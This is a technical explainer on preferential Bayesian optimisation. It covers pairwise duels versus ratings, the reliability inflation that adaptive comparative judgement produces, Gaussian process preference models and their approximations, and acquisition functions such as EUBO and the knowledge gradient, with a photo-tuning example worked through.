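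The five-point scoring scale was also very coarse, and more than 90% of the scans had a median score of 3 or 4. One radiologist gave nearly every scan a 4 but ranked the same scans consistently on both occasions, so this person could see differences too fine for the scale to record. A slider from 0 to 100 might have recorded some of them. The study shows that pairwise comparisons are more reliable than a five-point scale, but not that they are more reliable than ratings in general.

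Comparing pairs took the observers about three times as long as rating, but they made 220 comparisons and only 50 ratings, so each comparison took about two-thirds as long as a rating. The extra time went into ranking all 50 scans, which is unnecessary for someone who only wants the best one. With perfectly consistent answers, a knockout tournament finds the best of 50 in 49 comparisons. But a ranking does not show whether any scan is good enough for a diagnosis, so a hospital that needs a minimum standard still needs ratings.

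To test accuracy, researchers need images whose true order they know. Hoeijmakers and colleagues describe an earlier study by Phelps and colleagues (2015), who digitally blurred ten chest X-rays by different amounts. Observers' answers matched the true sharpness better when they compared pairs than when they used a rating scale. Letting them rate the images again, or showing them the best and worst images for reference, did not noticeably improve the ratings.

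### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Schools have used comparisons on a much larger scale. In comparative judgement, a panel of teachers or examiners repeatedly picks the better of two pieces of work, and a program turns the results into scores with a model such as Bradley–Terry. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a trial that ended in 2009, in which 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons between some 350 design portfolios. The adaptive program paired portfolios that had done about equally well in earlier rounds, because the result of an even match is the most informative.

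The usual measure of quality in this field is scale separation reliability, an estimate of how much of the spread in the scores is real:

reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error of the scores) / (variance of the scores).

In the portfolio trial, the scores had a standard deviation of about 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, giving a reliability of 1 − 0.67²/3² = 0.95. Other adaptive studies had similar results. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays and 23 judges. Supporters concluded that comparisons were often more reliable than ordinary marking. But each portfolio in the trial was compared at least 17 times by various judges, while an ordinary examination is marked by one or two people. Even if the 0.95 were sound, some of the advantage could come from having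 more judges.

The figure was not sound, however. Bramley and Wheadon (2015) simulated adaptive studies in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* and found that even random data could produce a reliability above 0.8. If judges decide every comparison by tossing a coin, about one essay in 16 wins all of its first four rounds. Its opponents had also been winning before they met it, so the model places it far above the average. From then on, lucky essays mostly meet other lucky essays, and unlucky ones other unlucky ones. The program hardly ever pairs a top essay with a bottom one, so few comparisons can show that the two are equally good. The scores therefore spread out, and the formula treats the spread as real differences in quality.

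Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same inflation with real judges and English essays. The adaptive study had a reported reliability of 0.97, but this fell to 0.82 when judges compared every possible pair in a subset of the essays. A separate study without adaptive pairing had a reliability of only 0.70, yet its scores matched the principal examiner's marks slightly better than the adaptive scores did.

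The safest check is to have two panels judge the same work independently. Kimbell reports that when the International Baccalaureate tried this with essays, the reliability was 0.95 but the two panels' scores correlated at only 0.64. If both panels had measured the same quality with a reliability of 0.95, the correlation would have been about 0.95 too. The panels may also have had different ideas of a good essay. The gap was much smaller in two studies of mathematics, where the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87 and the reliability was around 0.9.

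The company behind the software responded by making the pairing less adaptive. The original program looked for pairs in which the stronger portfolio had odds of 2 to 1. Simulations by Rangel-Smith and Lynch (2018), summarised by Kimbell, led to a recommended minimum of about 4.5 to 1, with at least 15 rounds before anyone relies on the reliability figure. With odds of 4.5 to 1, each comparison provides about 60% of the maximum information, instead of 90% with odds of 2 to 1. For 100 pieces of work, 15 rounds come to about 750 comparisons.

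Bramley agreed that this would remove the bias but asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the effort. No More Marking, which *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) describes as the largest platform for comparative judgement, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* (2022) recommends 41 comparisons per item, though it adds that the number partly depends on how many items there are and how much they differ.

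PBO is also adaptive, and an owner who answers 30 duels will see most versions of the photograph only once or twice. Adaptive pairing can still be a good way to search. In Rangel-Smith and Lynch's simulations, adaptive pairing with expert judges reached a given level of true reliability ten rounds sooner than random pairing. The problem arises when someone uses the same answers to decide how far to trust the result. A Gaussian process limits how far the utilities can spread, but if the user sets the error size σ too low, the model will still treat lucky wins as real differences.

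### Judging text: people and language models

People who judge text do not always prefer the answer they rate higher. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover compared ratings and rankings of the same pairs of answers from language models. They converted each pair of ratings into "response 1", "response 2" or "equal", and counted the two formats as consistent if the ranking gave the same result. They call the mismatch a "feedback inconsistency problem".

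Some of this mismatch would occur even if the formats were equally good, and it does not show which format is right. In the earlier example with a gap of 1, a person chooses the better of two answers 76% of the time. If that person compares the same two answers twice, with independent errors, the second choice will contradict the first 36% of the time. Rounding adds to the mismatch, because a person who rates both answers 7 but prefers the first counts as inconsistent, even though a slight preference is compatible with two sevens. To show that the format changes people's opinions, researchers have to find more disagreement between formats than within each one.

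Language models can also act as judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi and colleagues found that model judges were easier to sway when they compared two answers than when they scored each one separately. To see how this can happen, suppose two answers both deserve a 7, and a confident tone adds 0.3 to the judge's impression of one of them. A judge that gives whole-number scores still gives both a 7, but a judge that compares them picks the confident answer every time, because nothing else separates the two.

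The sensitivity to small differences that makes duels useful therefore extends to irrelevant ones. A model with such a bias would answer very consistently, so measuring agreement would not reveal it. The finding is about models, and people may behave differently. But someone tuning a photograph could also prefer the brighter or more colourful version in a direct comparison and later find it too much.

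### Six ways of asking, tested inside a search

In the studies described so far, people judged a fixed set of items. In PBO, the answers also determine what the person sees next, so an error can send the search in the wrong direction. In a paper written in 2022 and published in 2026, Ou and colleagues tested several formats inside such a search.

They recruited 635 people online and kept 360 after quality checks. Half adjusted the colours of photographs through five settings, including brightness and colour temperature. The other half adjusted four settings of a language model that summarised news articles. Each person worked on three photographs or three articles and used only one of six interfaces, which left 30 people for each combination of interface and task:

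- One option with a rating slider.
- Two options, with a choice of the better one or a tie.
- Several options, each with its own slider.
- Several options to rank, without ties.
- Several options to rank, with ties.
- Several options to place in ranked slots with labels from "Terrible" to "Excellent", with ties. The distance between two options then shows how much better one is.

In the first four rounds, people saw settings spread evenly over the whole range. From the fifth round on, an optimiser chose the settings, and people could stop when they were satisfied. The program ended any search that reached 20 rounds.

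In both tasks, people spent less time per item when comparing pairs than when rating single items. This figure can be misleading because the researchers divided the time for each round by the number of options on the screen. For the summaries, comparing two took about as long as rating one, so the advantage comes from dividing by two. For the photographs, the gain in speed was real, because people chose between two versions faster than they rated one.

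People also used fewer rounds with pairs than with single ratings. Comparing pairs may help people find a good photograph sooner, but there are other explanations. Each round with a pair shows two options, so fewer rounds need not mean fewer pictures. The optimisers also differed. Interfaces with sliders used ordinary Bayesian optimisation, while the pair interface used a preferential method that always includes the best option so far. Seeing that option in every round may make it easier to decide to stop. Ou and colleagues tested the optimisers on four artificial functions and found that all of them beat random search, but this does not rule out that one was better than another.

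The statistics also overstate the evidence. The size of the test statistics for the number of rounds implies that the researchers counted each person's three tasks as independent, giving 90 observations per group instead of 30. One person's searches tend to have similar lengths, so the true uncertainty is larger.

For the photographs, people were about equally satisfied whether they used pairs or single ratings, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. For the summaries, average satisfaction was 64 out of 100 with pairs and 57 with single ratings. This difference is not significant according to the results section, but significant according to the table of results and the discussion. Pairs may have saved effort, but the study gives little evidence that they led to better photographs.

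Ou and colleagues advise against single ratings in a search. They recommend pairs when decisions have to be fast, and otherwise the ranked list with distances, especially when people will answer only a few questions. Their main argument for the list, that it led to higher utility than every other interface in both tasks, conflicts with their table of results. The difference in learned utility between pairs and the list is −0.170 for photographs and +0.229 for summaries, and the opposite signs mean that pairs did better than the list in one of the tasks. If the list did better for photographs, as they report, then pairs did better for summaries. The table also shows no significant difference for summaries between the recommended list and either of the two plain ranking interfaces, although they write that there was one.

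The measure is also a problem because the zero and unit of a latent utility are arbitrary. A higher number from one interface therefore does not mean that its users got a better photograph than users of another. A fair comparison would show the final photographs from all six groups, in random order, to the people who made them or to new judges. Ou and colleagues calculated some objective measures, but for photographs these recorded only how much the colours had changed.

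The best evidence for the ranked list comes from the questionnaire. In the photograph task, people who used the list rated the clarity of their own feedback at 83 out of 100, compared with 69 for pairs. They were no more satisfied with the outcome, and each round took them longer. The study does not show that a list with distances leads to better results than pairs, though it may be a good way to collect more information in each round.

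### When to ask for duels, and when for ratings

Duels have the clearest advantage when people can see both options together and the differences are small, as with the less varied set of CT scans. They also help when people have no usable unit, as with the distances between cities, or when several judges differ in strictness. Duels are also better suited to long sessions, because a person's rating standard can drift.

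Ratings make more sense when the options differ widely, when people can experience only one option at a time, or when the result has to meet a minimum standard. They are also less of a disadvantage when people already share a well-defined scale, though a scale with only five steps may hide differences people can see.

When it is unclear which format is better, Shah and colleagues suggest running a small trial that collects answers in both formats on items with known values, then choosing based on the estimated errors. The true values of the photograph's versions are unknown, but the owner could measure consistency instead by judging ten pairs in both formats and repeating everything the next day. A consistency rate based on ten pairs has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so only a very large difference between the formats would show up. The trial would also take 60 answers,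 twice as many as the search itself. That effort is worthwhile for a company whose photo tool will have thousands of users, but not for one person with one photograph.

Duels are a reasonable choice for that person, because both versions fit on the screen and most of the remaining candidates will probably look similar after a few rounds. Ratings could be more informative at the start, when one version may be almost black and another almost white, but the model would then have to combine ratings with comparisons. Duels can't show whether the winning version is good enough to keep, so it is worth asking the person that at the end.

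## Fitting a utility function to comparisons

After a few duels, the program has a list of winners and losers, and needs from it an estimate of the owner's utility for every setting of the two sliders. The usual model is still Chu and Ghahramani's. It multiplies p(f), the prior probability that the Gaussian process gives a possible utility function f, by the probability of each answer:

p(f | answers) ∝ p(f) × Φ(g₁ / √2σ) × Φ(g₂ / √2σ) × …

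Here gᵢ is the winner's utility minus the loser's in duel i, and σ is the random error in one impression, as before. The factors after p(f) form the likelihood, and the result is the posterior. An answer makes functions that place the winner well below the loser much less probable, but hardly affects functions that place the winner well above. The logistic link can replace Φ with no other change to the formula.

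### One duel by hand

Suppose the owner prefers a warm version of the photograph, A at (0.5, 0.74), to the neutral version, B at (0.5, 0.5). Each utility has prior mean 0 and variance 1. With a length scale of 0.2, the correlation between the two utilities is about 0.5, so the gap f(A) − f(B) has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. Let the errors in the two impressions add another 1 to this variance, so σ is 0.71.

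The owner's choice depends on the gap in utility plus the error. Before the comparison, this noisy gap has a mean of 0, a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Because A won, we know only that the noisy gap was positive. The positive half of a normal curve has an average of 0.80 standard deviations, so the expected noisy gap is now 1.13. Half of its variance comes from the utilities and half from error, so the expected gap in utility is half of 1.13, or 0.56. By symmetry, A's expected utility rises by 0.28 and B's falls by 0.28.

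If A wins the first duel, it has a 2/3 chance of winning the second. A wins both duels if the gap is larger than the error against A in each duel. The gap and the two errors are independent and have the same normal distribution, so the gap is the largest of the three with probability 1/3. A wins the first duel with probability 1/2, so the chance of a second win after a first is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3.

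A third version, C at (0.63, 0.70), is a little brighter than A and slightly less warm. Its utility has a correlation of 0.8 with A's and 0.5 with B's, so its covariance with the gap between them is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. C's expected utility rises by 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.17, even though nobody has seen it. If C were equally correlated with A and B, its expected utility would not change.

The duel reduces the standard deviation of the gap from 1 to 0.83, but it reduces that of A's own utility only from 1 to 0.96, because the owner may like both versions or neither. Error bars around a fitted utility curve therefore stay wide even where the order of the settings is fairly clear. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) gives this lasting uncertainty at settings the person has already seen as a reason PBO needs its own acquisition functions.

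### Why thirty duels need an approximation

To turn the product above into probabilities, the program has to divide it by the total probability of the answers. With the probit link, this total is the chance that all the noisy gaps come out in the observed direction. It is 1/2 for one duel and has a short formula for two. For 30 overlapping duels, it is an integral in 30 dimensions that the program has to calculate numerically.

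Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga proved in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) that the exact posterior is nevertheless a skew Gaussian process, which is like an ordinary one except that its bell curves can lean to one side. The posterior for the gap between A and B leans because it is a normal curve multiplied by an S-shaped one, which removes much of the left half and little of the right. The exact formula still contains the difficult integral. Benavoli and Azzimonti say in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) that the logistic link has no such formula.

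Three common methods replace the skewed posterior with a normal one:

- The Laplace approximation finds the most probable utilities and fits a normal curve to the posterior's peak.
- Expectation propagation adjusts a normal distribution, one answer at a time, until its means and variances match those the answers imply.
- A variational approximation searches for the normal distribution closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness heavily penalises giving probability to functions that the posterior nearly rules out, so the result is often too narrow.

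With only one duel, we can compare all three with the exact answer. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the gap after A's win, and the probability that A has the higher utility. The error variance is 1 in the "noisy" columns, as in the example, and 0.0002 in the "near-perfect" columns.

| Method | Gap, noisy | A is better, noisy | Gap, near-perfect | A is better, near-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
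| Exact | 0.56 ± 0.83 | 75% | 0.80 ± 0.60 | over 99% |
| Laplace | 0.51 ± 0.81 | 73% | 0.05 ± 0.27 | 57% |
| Expectation propagation | 0.56 ± 0.83 | 75% | 0.80 ± 0.60 | 91% |
| Variational | 0.56 ± 0.82 | 75% | 0.88 ± 0.30 | over 99% |

With noisy answers, the choice between the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation hardly matters. With near-perfect answers, the posterior for A's utility minus B's is almost exactly the right half of a normal curve. The Laplace approximation is centred on the peak of this posterior, which is close to zero. Expectation propagation gets the mean and spread right, but its symmetrical curve extends below zero and gives B a 9% chance of being better.

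Takeno, Nomura and Karasuyama (2023), in *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes*, found the same pattern with 50 random duels. When they compared whole searches on artificial functions, the Laplace version did worst, behind a version that differed only in using expectation propagation. But the answers in these experiments were as consistent as those in the near-perfect columns, and few people judge photographs that reliably. The one-duel figures suggest that the Laplace approximation does less harm when a real person is answering, although small errors could add up over 30 overlapping duels. Menn and colleagues still use the approximation to tune robots from human preferences.

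### Sampling, and what each method costs

The alternative is to draw random samples from the exact posterior. Each duel reveals only the sign of a noisy gap between the two options' utilities. If the sizes of the gaps were also known, they would be ordinary measurements with normal errors, and the exact formulas for Bayesian optimisation would apply. The program can therefore sample a list of gaps whose signs match every answer, apply the formulas, and average the results over many such lists.

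Drawing lists at random and keeping those that agree with the duels is impractical, because with 30 unrelated duels only about one list in a billion would pass. Gibbs sampling instead redraws one gap at a time, given all the others, and never leaves the permitted region. In a test by Takeno and colleagues, it took 0.54 seconds, while the sampler used by Benavoli and colleagues took 1.61 seconds. Gibbs sampling also needed fewer samples, because its successive samples were less alike.

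Half a second is a short wait for the owner of the photograph, but the program then takes longer to average over the samples for every candidate it considers. Takeno and colleagues' "hallucination believer" method avoids this by drawing a single list of gaps in each round and treating it as real data. Its searches took about as long as those with a normal approximation and found better settings for the same number of duels. Sampling also limits the choice of acquisition function. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, for example, derives its acquisition function exactly for an ordinary Gaussian process but leaves the skew version to future work.

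The Laplace approximation is the fastest of these methods because it needs only a few rounds of matrix arithmetic. For any Gaussian process, the time this arithmetic takes grows with the cube of the amount of data, and the memory it needs grows with the square. This is not a problem for 30 duels, which involve at most 60 settings. For large datasets, Benavoli and Azzimonti combine the variational method with a small set of representative points, so the time grows only in proportion to the amount of data. They use this combination for a film recommender.

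The Laplace approximation or expectation propagation is a reasonable choice for the photograph if the owner's answers are noisy, and sampling is reasonable if they are very consistent.

### A utility for each setting, or a probability for each pair

González and colleagues join the two settings in a duel into one input and train a Gaussian process classifier to predict which side wins. For the photograph, this input has four numbers, while a utility model's input has two. With 21 positions per slider, the classifier has to cover 194,040 ordered pairs, compared with the 441 values a utility model has to estimate.

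The classifier gives no utility to maximise, so González and colleagues score each setting by its average chance of beating all the others, which they call the soft-Copeland score. This average has no simple formula either, so they estimate it from a random sample of other settings. They take the setting with the highest score as the estimated best.

With an ordinary kernel on the four numbers, the classifier also has to learn facts that a utility model has built in. For example, at a length scale of 0.2, the kernel gives a correlation of only 0.04 between the duel of (0.7, 0.8) against (0.5, 0.5) and the same duel with left and right swapped. Seeing the left option win the first duel would therefore hardly change the prediction for the swapped one, although both compare the same two options. The classifier could also predict that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

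A kernel designed for duels removes both problems. Write h(x, x′) = f(x) − f(x′) for the utility gap in a duel. The covariance between the gaps in two duels, x₁ against x₁′ and x₂ against x₂′, is

Cov(f(x₁) − f(x₁′), f(x₂) − f(x₂′)).

Multiplying out the two differences gives four covariances between single utilities, each of which is a value of the original kernel k:

k(x₁, x₂) + k(x₁′, x₂′) − k(x₁, x₂′) − k(x₁′, x₂).

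The *dueling kernel*, also called the preference kernel, gives the covariance between the utility gaps in two duels. Swapping the two options in a duel reverses the sign of its gap, so the original and swapped gaps have a correlation of −1. The gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so the utilities cannot rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

In the worked example, the covariance between "C against B" and "A against B" is 0.8 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.8. Both gaps have a variance of 1, so after A beats B, the expected gap between C and B is 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.45. This matches the earlier result, where C rose by 0.17 and B fell by 0.28. The model now gives C a 63% chance of beating B.

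*A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) credits Houlsby and colleagues with showing that preference learning is equivalent to classification with this kernel. Ordinary classification software can therefore fit a utility model. Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, use the kernel with the logistic link. They estimate any gap as a weighted sum of dueling-kernel values, with one weight per past duel, and find the weights by numerical optimisation.

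Their measure of uncertainty depends on which pairs the person has judged but not on the answers. It also treats every answer as if it came from the most lopsided duel possible, which is the least informative kind. If utilities can differ by as much as 3, the formula assumes about five and a half times as much noise as an even duel would justify. This assumption helps with their mathematical guarantees but makes the error bars wider than a typical answer warrants.

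The pair classifier's advantage is that it can represent a person whose preferences really are circular. But Benavoli and Azzimonti note that models of this kind need a lot of data to learn that preferences are consistent. With 30 answers, it is better to build consistency into the model unless there is good reason to think the person's preferences are inconsistent.

### Fixing the scale

A prior mean of 0 fixes the arbitrary zero of the utility scale. Benavoli and Azzimonti fix its unit by dividing all utilities by the size of the error. The remaining choice is the prior spread of the utilities relative to the error, which expresses how consistent the person is likely to be.

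The owner can help to set this ratio by estimating how often they would make the same choice if they saw a random pair twice. For settings too far apart to be correlated, the model's answer is

chance of the same choice = 1/2 + arcsin(v / (v + σ²)) / π,

where v is the prior variance of a utility and the arcsine is in radians. If v equals σ², the owner repeats the choice 67% of the time. For a figure of 80%, the utilities need a standard deviation about twice the error. Takeno and colleagues fixed the error variance at 0.0001, which corresponds to 99.5%. That suits their artificial functions but not a real person.

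### Setting length scales from few answers

The standard method chooses the length scales that make the observed answers most probable. Takeno and colleagues do this every ten duels and fit a separate length scale for each input, so brightness and warmth could have different ones.

A few answers give very little information about length scales. A single duel gives none, because each side has a 50% chance of winning whatever θ is. The probability that A and C both beat B is 31.5% with the correlations in the example, and 30.4% with a θ so short that all three utilities are unrelated. These two answers are therefore only 4% more likely under the smoother model, which is far too small a difference to choose between the models.

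The program should therefore start with a plausible θ, taken from earlier users if there are any, and let the answers change it slowly. It can also refit the model with half and double that value. θ hardly matters if the estimated best photograph stays in the same area, but if it moves far across the square, the result depends more on the assumed θ than on the answers.

Even with a sensible length scale, the model may still be unsure of many preferences after 30 answers. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated a woman choosing her home temperature between 10 and 25 degrees, with a utility that had three peaks. After 19 answers, two of them wrong, the model could not tell whether she preferred 20 degrees to 18 degrees, a temperature that had not appeared in any duel. After 40 answers, it was almost certain that she did. The photograph could need more answers because it has two sliders instead of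 one, or fewer because its utility may well have only one peak.

### Signs of a bad fit

The simplest check is to record the predicted probability before each duel. If the favourites in 20 duels had an average predicted chance of 70%, 14 of them should win, give or take two. If only ten do, the model is probably overconfident, perhaps because σ is too small. The check is less sensitive when most duels are nearly even.

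An estimated length scale at the edge of its permitted range is another warning. A very long length scale makes the utility almost flat, and a very short one means each answer applies only to the settings in that duel. Either can happen when the answers are too few or too inconsistent to show a pattern.

Dependence between answers is harder to detect. It can arise when the owner carries one impression of a version from duel to duel. If three versions are equally good, the first beats both others a quarter of the time when each duel has new, independent errors, and a third of the time when each version's error persists. This matters in PBO because a reference point may appear in many duels.

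Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated this problem with 80 answers in which each temperature kept the same error throughout. The standard model treated the errors as real preferences, and its error bars were much too narrow. A model with one persistent error per temperature did better. To check for persistent errors in the photograph task, the program can ask the owner to compare the reference point with a nearly identical version. If the reference wins far more often than the length scale allows, the owner may be responding to a remembered impression instead of the picture.

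## Choosing the next candidate

Once the model is fitted, the acquisition function scores possible duels, and the program shows the owner the one with the highest score.

### Why the least predictable duel can be a waste

Choosing the duel whose result is hardest to predict can waste duels, because a result may be unpredictable even when the model has almost nothing left to learn from it. González and colleagues point out that two equally good options stay near a 50% win rate however often someone compares them. If each wins 50 of 100 duels, the program can estimate the win rate to within about 5 percentage points, but either option is still about equally likely to win the next duel.

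Suppose the current best version of the photograph has an expected utility of 1.0. Candidate A is slightly brighter and has an expected utility of 0.9. The gap between its utility and that of the current best is fairly certain, with a standard deviation of only 0.2. Candidate B comes from a part of the square the owner has not seen. Its expected utility is 0.5, and the gap between its utility and that of the current best has a standard deviation of 1.2.

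As in the previous section, the owner's errors add a variance of 1 to each duel. A has a 46% chance of beating the current best, and B has a 37% chance. The duel with A is harder to predict, but mainly because the owner's answers are inconsistent. The model's estimate of A's win rate has a standard deviation of only 8 percentage points, compared with 30 for B, so an answer about B would be much more informative.

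González and colleagues' *pure exploration* rule therefore selects the duel with the most uncertain win rate, not the one with the most uncertain answer. In the example it selects B. The rule ignores how good the options are likely to be, so it may ask the owner to compare two dark, cold versions that they would never choose. A similar rule did poorly in the 2007 experiment with computer-rendered materials.

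### Expected improvement and near copies

Brochu and colleagues adapted expected improvement to duels in their 2007 tool. As *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes it, the rule takes the highest expected utility among the settings the person has seen, then chooses the setting with the highest expected improvement over that value as the candidate.

This rule wrongly treats the utility of the current best as known. It uses the uncertainty in the candidate's own utility, which duels hardly reduce. For example, after the warm version won the duel in the previous section, an almost identical copy of it has an expected improvement of 0.38, compared with 0.27 for a setting far from both versions. The rule would therefore choose the copy, although comparing two nearly identical pictures reveals almost nothing.

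Using the uncertainty in the gap between the two options reverses the order. The copy's expected improvement falls to nearly zero, because its utility must be almost the same as the warm version's. The distant setting's expected improvement rises to 0.42.

The 2007 experiment may have helped the rule, because its 38 materials were distinct and the program had no near copies to propose. With continuous sliders, the rule can keep returning to the area around the current best. González and colleagues criticise it for this kind of greedy behaviour.

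### Copeland expected improvement and dueling Thompson sampling

González and colleagues' other two rules use the soft-Copeland score, which is a setting's chance of beating another, averaged over all the others. Under *Copeland expected improvement*, the program refits the model for each of a duel's two possible answers and records how much the highest score would rise. It then averages the two rises, weighted by each answer's probability. Suppose the highest score is now 0.70. A win for the left option, which has a 60% chance, would raise it to 0.74, and a win for the right would raise it to 0.71. The duel's expected improvement is then 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.028.

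All this refitting is slow. One slider with 33 positions gives 528 pairs, so scoring them all takes about a thousand refits before each question. Two such sliders give 592,416 pairs and require more than a million refits.

*Dueling Thompson sampling* is much faster. It chooses the two options in separate steps:

1. The program draws one random function from the model, as a guess at the person's preferences. It calculates every setting's soft-Copeland score under that guess and takes the setting with the highest score as the first option.
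2. It then finds the opponent against which the first option's win rate is most uncertain under the full model.

After three answers about the photograph, one random function may peak among the warm versions and the next among the cold ones, so the first step explores widely. With more answers, the random functions become more alike and their peaks cluster around the best settings. The second step rarely selects a clearly bad opponent, because the first option would almost certainly win and there would be little uncertainty about its win rate.

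González and colleagues tested these rules on four artificial functions, one with a single input and three with two. A simulated judge compared the function's values at two settings and chose between them with probabilities given by the logistic link. Each search began with five random duels and was limited to 200 duels. The researchers repeated most searches 20 times, but ran Copeland expected improvement only five times, and only on the function with one input, because it was slow.

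Dueling Thompson sampling did best on all four functions. Pure exploration did reasonably well but became less effective with two inputs, and random duels settled on a worse setting. Copeland expected improvement concentrated too early on settings that already looked good. Brochu's method did poorly, but its acquisition function may not be at fault, because the method also used a different model. González and colleagues blame both the greedy choice of duels and the model's poorly calibrated probabilities.

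They also compared dueling Thompson sampling with Sparring, a *bandit method*, which chooses repeatedly among separate options and learns nothing about one option from its neighbours. On a function with two inputs, Sparring had about 900 options and had to try each at least once before making any progress. The researchers ran Sparring for 4,000 rounds, until it had almost converged, but gave dueling Thompson sampling only 200 duels. The comparison shows how much a search gains from assuming that similar settings have similar utilities. It is weaker evidence about which acquisition function is best, since any of the Gaussian process rules can use that assumption.

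### The expected utility of the best option

The *expected utility of the best option*, or EUBO, gives a duel a high score if the better of its two options is likely to be very good. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, introduced it for experiments that measure several outcomes at once. Astudillo and colleagues then applied it to PBO and extended it to choices among more than two options, under the name qEUBO. For a pair of settings x and x′,

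EUBO(x, x′) = E[max(f(x), f(x′))] = m′ + ΔΦ(Δ/s) + sφ(Δ/s).

Here m and m′ are the expected utilities of the two settings, Δ = m − m′, s is the standard deviation of f(x) − f(x′), and φ is the standard normal density. The formula assumes that the posterior is normal, as it is under the Laplace approximation.

For the duel between the current best and candidate A, Δ is 0.1 and s is 0.2, so Δ/s is 0.5:

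EUBO = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 1.04.

For candidate B, Δ is 0.5 and s is 1.2, so Δ/s is 0.42:

EUBO = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.66 + 1.2 × 0.37 = 1.27.

A and B are about equally likely to be better than the current best, with probabilities of 31% and 34%. But if A is better, it is better by only 0.13 on average, compared with 0.80 for B. The program therefore tries B, although B's expected utility is much lower than A's.

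If the program always compares a candidate with the current best, ranking candidates by EUBO is the same as ranking them by expected improvement, calculated using the uncertainty in the gap between the two. Using this uncertainty avoids the problem with near copies of the current best. EUBO can also choose both options instead of keeping one fixed.

Lin and colleagues justify the rule by supposing that the next duel is the last, so the program must recommend one setting after the answer. They define the duel's value as the expected utility of that recommendation, and prove that if the person never makes errors, a duel with the highest EUBO also has the highest value.

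The proof first shows that a duel's value is at least its EUBO, because the program can recommend the winner, which gives an expected utility equal to the EUBO. It then considers the most valuable duel and the setting the program would recommend after each of the two possible answers. The recommendation is always one of these two settings, so it cannot be better than the better of them. A duel between them therefore has an EUBO at least as high as the value of the most valuable duel. The highest EUBO and the highest value must then be equal.

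The guarantee is weaker when the judge makes errors: EUBO's duel may be worth less than the best duel would be with a perfect judge, but by at most 0.43σ, where σ is the error in one impression. In the example, σ is 0.71, so the shortfall can be as much as 0.30. Even with a perfect answer, the duel with B would raise the expected utility of the recommendation by only 0.27, so the guarantee is almost useless for a judge this inconsistent.

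### Looking ahead with an imperfect judge

The *knowledge gradient* scores a duel by how much its answer should raise the highest expected utility in the model, and it takes the person's errors into account. Until 2026, researchers had only approximated it for duels, because even one more answer makes the posterior non-normal. In *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, Wu and Gardner showed that the expected utilities after one more duel nevertheless have an exact formula. For any setting z, if x beats x′,

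new expected utility of z = m(z) + (φ(t) / Φ(t)) × Cov(f(z), f(x) − f(x′)) / √(s² + 2σ²),

where m(z) is the expected utility before the duel and t = (m − m′) / √(s² + 2σ²). This is the calculation that raised the expected utility of an unseen version by 0.17 in the previous section. The program finds the highest expected utility after each possible answer, weights the two by their probabilities, and subtracts the present maximum.

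Because a duel has only two possible answers, the knowledge gradient has an exact formula. It has no such formula in ordinary Bayesian optimisation, where a trial can return infinitely many different numbers. The program still has to search for four settings at once: the two to compare and the best recommendation after each possible answer. The formula is exact only for the next answer, and Wu and Gardner still use a normal approximation for the answers already collected.

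For simplicity, suppose the program can recommend only the current best or the candidate. If B wins, its expected utility rises from 0.50 below the current best to 0.43 above it, so the program would switch to B. B wins 37% of the time, so the duel is worth 0.37 × 0.43 = 0.16. If A wins, its expected utility rises only from 0.10 below the current best to 0.07 below it. The program would recommend the current best either way, so the duel with A is worth nothing. EUBO gives this duel a gain of 0.04, because it is calculated as if the owner always recognised the better photograph. The example also contradicts Wu and Gardner's statement that EUBO is a lower bound on the knowledge gradient when the person makes errors.

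This difference affects which pictures the owner sees late in the search. Wu and Gardner found that, once a search had found a promising area, EUBO tended to select two settings very close together near the estimated best. The knowledge gradient selected settings spread around it, so that the answer would show which direction increased the utility. The wider spacing is probably more useful with a real owner, who would choose almost at random between nearly identical pictures.

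Wider spacing can also be a mistake. In a case study on a function with two inputs, where the simulated judge made no errors, EUBO's final choice after 50 duels had a regret of 0.0182, compared with 0.0191 for the knowledge gradient. The knowledge gradient assumed the judge would make errors, so it avoided close comparisons that this judge could have answered perfectly. The difference is tiny, and the case study gives no average over repeated searches, but it shows that the knowledge gradient depends on a realistic error size.

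### What the later benchmarks show

Astudillo and colleagues compared EUBO with several other rules on six problems with four to seven inputs. Three were artificial functions and one was a car design problem. The other two came from human data: preferences among 100 kinds of sushi, and 100 comparisons in which people chose the animation that looked more like fire. The researchers fitted a model to the fire comparisons and used it as the simulated judge, so no person answered questions during a search.

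Each search began with four random duels per input, followed by 150 duels chosen by the rule being tested. Averaged over 50 or 100 repeats, EUBO did best on every problem except the car design. The competitors included a version of Thompson sampling that takes the peaks of two random functions as the two options. Astudillo and colleagues left out González and colleagues' dueling Thompson sampling because they considered that its soft-Copeland score would take too much computation with this many inputs. Their results therefore do not show that EUBO would beat it on a problem with two sliders.

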